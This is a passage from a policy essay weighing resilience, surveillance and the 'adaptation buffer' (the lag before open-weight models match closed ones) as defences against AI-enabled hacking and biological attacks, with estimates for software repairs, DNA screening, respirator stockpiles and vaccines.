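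Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best evidence comes from software. Fuzzers, programs that feed odd input to other programs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of such places and to reward people who report flaws.

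Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent. A fuzzer finds a fault, but an expert must then work out how to exploit it, whereas the best models of 2026 could take over a whole simulated network. The precedent also has little bearing on biology, where defenders can't release a repair that reaches most people overnight.

The main weakness of resilience is that governments have been bad at it. It needs money, legislation and years of cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and think it explains why emergency powers look attractive. They answer that restrictions are brittle. If a government relies on keeping models scarce and somebody finds a much cheaper way to train them, the protection could disappear suddenly, leaving the government with no other defences ready.

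### Surveillance and world government

Resilience may not be enough against an attack that kills a large part of humanity. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that protecting civilisation in general from discoveries that enable such attacks would take both far stronger preventive policing, to stop individuals, and far stronger global governance, to stop states. Policing in most countries would not help much if one country let its citizens release a disease that spread to all the others. As an extreme illustration of preventive policing, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" that lets officials monitor what they do.

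Even a very accurate system of this kind would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people among eight billion are planning mass murder, and the system identifies all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million innocent people, or 8,000 for each real plotter. The officials in charge would also have enormous power over everyone else. Hanson warns in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* against relying too heavily on governance, and a world government that went wrong would leave people nowhere to escape.

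Bostrom says the danger is a reason for stronger surveillance, but one that other reasons may outweigh. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that this reason's strength is "roughly proportional" to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Since nobody knows that probability, a government can't use the rule to decide how much surveillance to accept. But the rule does support starting with measures that restrict liberty only slightly. One is checking orders for synthetic DNA, which is also a kind of preventive policing but affects only people who order DNA.

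### What fits into the adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability, to prepare. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She supports limited efforts to lengthen this period, such as keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasts would also help, because defenders could start preparing before the capability appeared.

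The buffer is short, according to recent measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. If so, it might be nearly eight months for general ability and about a year for hacking. None of these figures is specific to biology.

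The table compares the gap in hacking, six to seven months, with the time that various defences have taken or would take. For biology, the same figure is only a stand-in.

| Defence | Time needed | Does it fit into six to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a company's own software | Often weeks: customers of one Anthropic product fixed over 2,100 flaws in three | Yes, for many flaws |
| Repairing the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported | Over three years at the pace of autumn 2026 | No |
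| DNA-screening rules | About three years, from a presidential order in October 2023 to new rules in November 2026 | No |
| Respirators for one American in seven | Unknown; nobody had a suitable design in 2022 | Only with a design and factories ready |
| A vaccine for a new disease | 11 months for COVID-19, from published genome to first US authorisation | No, and work can't start until the disease is known |

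The open-source repairs show how scarcity and preparation work together. In early November 2026, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unrepaired, and maintainers were repairing about 26 a week. The number they can repair before open-weight models catch up is

repairs per week × weeks of delay

In 28 weeks, the maintainers would repair 728 flaws, or 16% of the backlog. Keeping models private for longer gives them more weeks to work, which helps only if they are making repairs. Paying or helping them increases the number of repairs per week. Doubling either the weeks or the weekly repairs would raise the share to 33%, and doubling both would raise it to 65%.

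This calculation leaves out new flaws and treats every flaw as equally dangerous. Maintainers can repair the worst ones first, so they might remove much more than 16% of the danger. But a state with its own advanced model doesn't have to wait for an open one.

Governments could not have written the DNA-screening rules within six months at their actual pace, but they didn't have to wait for a dangerous model before starting. Toner thought in 2025 that there was already clear warning of models that could help beginners make known pathogens. By November 2026, governments had had about a year and a half to act on that warning. They used some of that time to write screening rules, but several rich countries also cut spending on pandemic defence.

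Building a stockpile is easier to speed up, because it depends mostly on money and factories. Supplying one American in seven would take about 48 million respirators. To make that many in six and a half months, factories would have to produce over seven million a month from the first day. If they started when the warning came, a year and a half before, fewer than three million a month would be enough.

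A longer gap between closed and open models helps much less with vaccines, because defenders may know that a certain kind of attack is becoming possible but don't know which disease an attacker will choose. Governments can still use that time to build factories, organise trials in advance, and install air filters that work against many diseases.

Toner does not claim that her strategy will always work. She is pessimistic about a world where AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, because the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all of them. Somebody might also discover a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.
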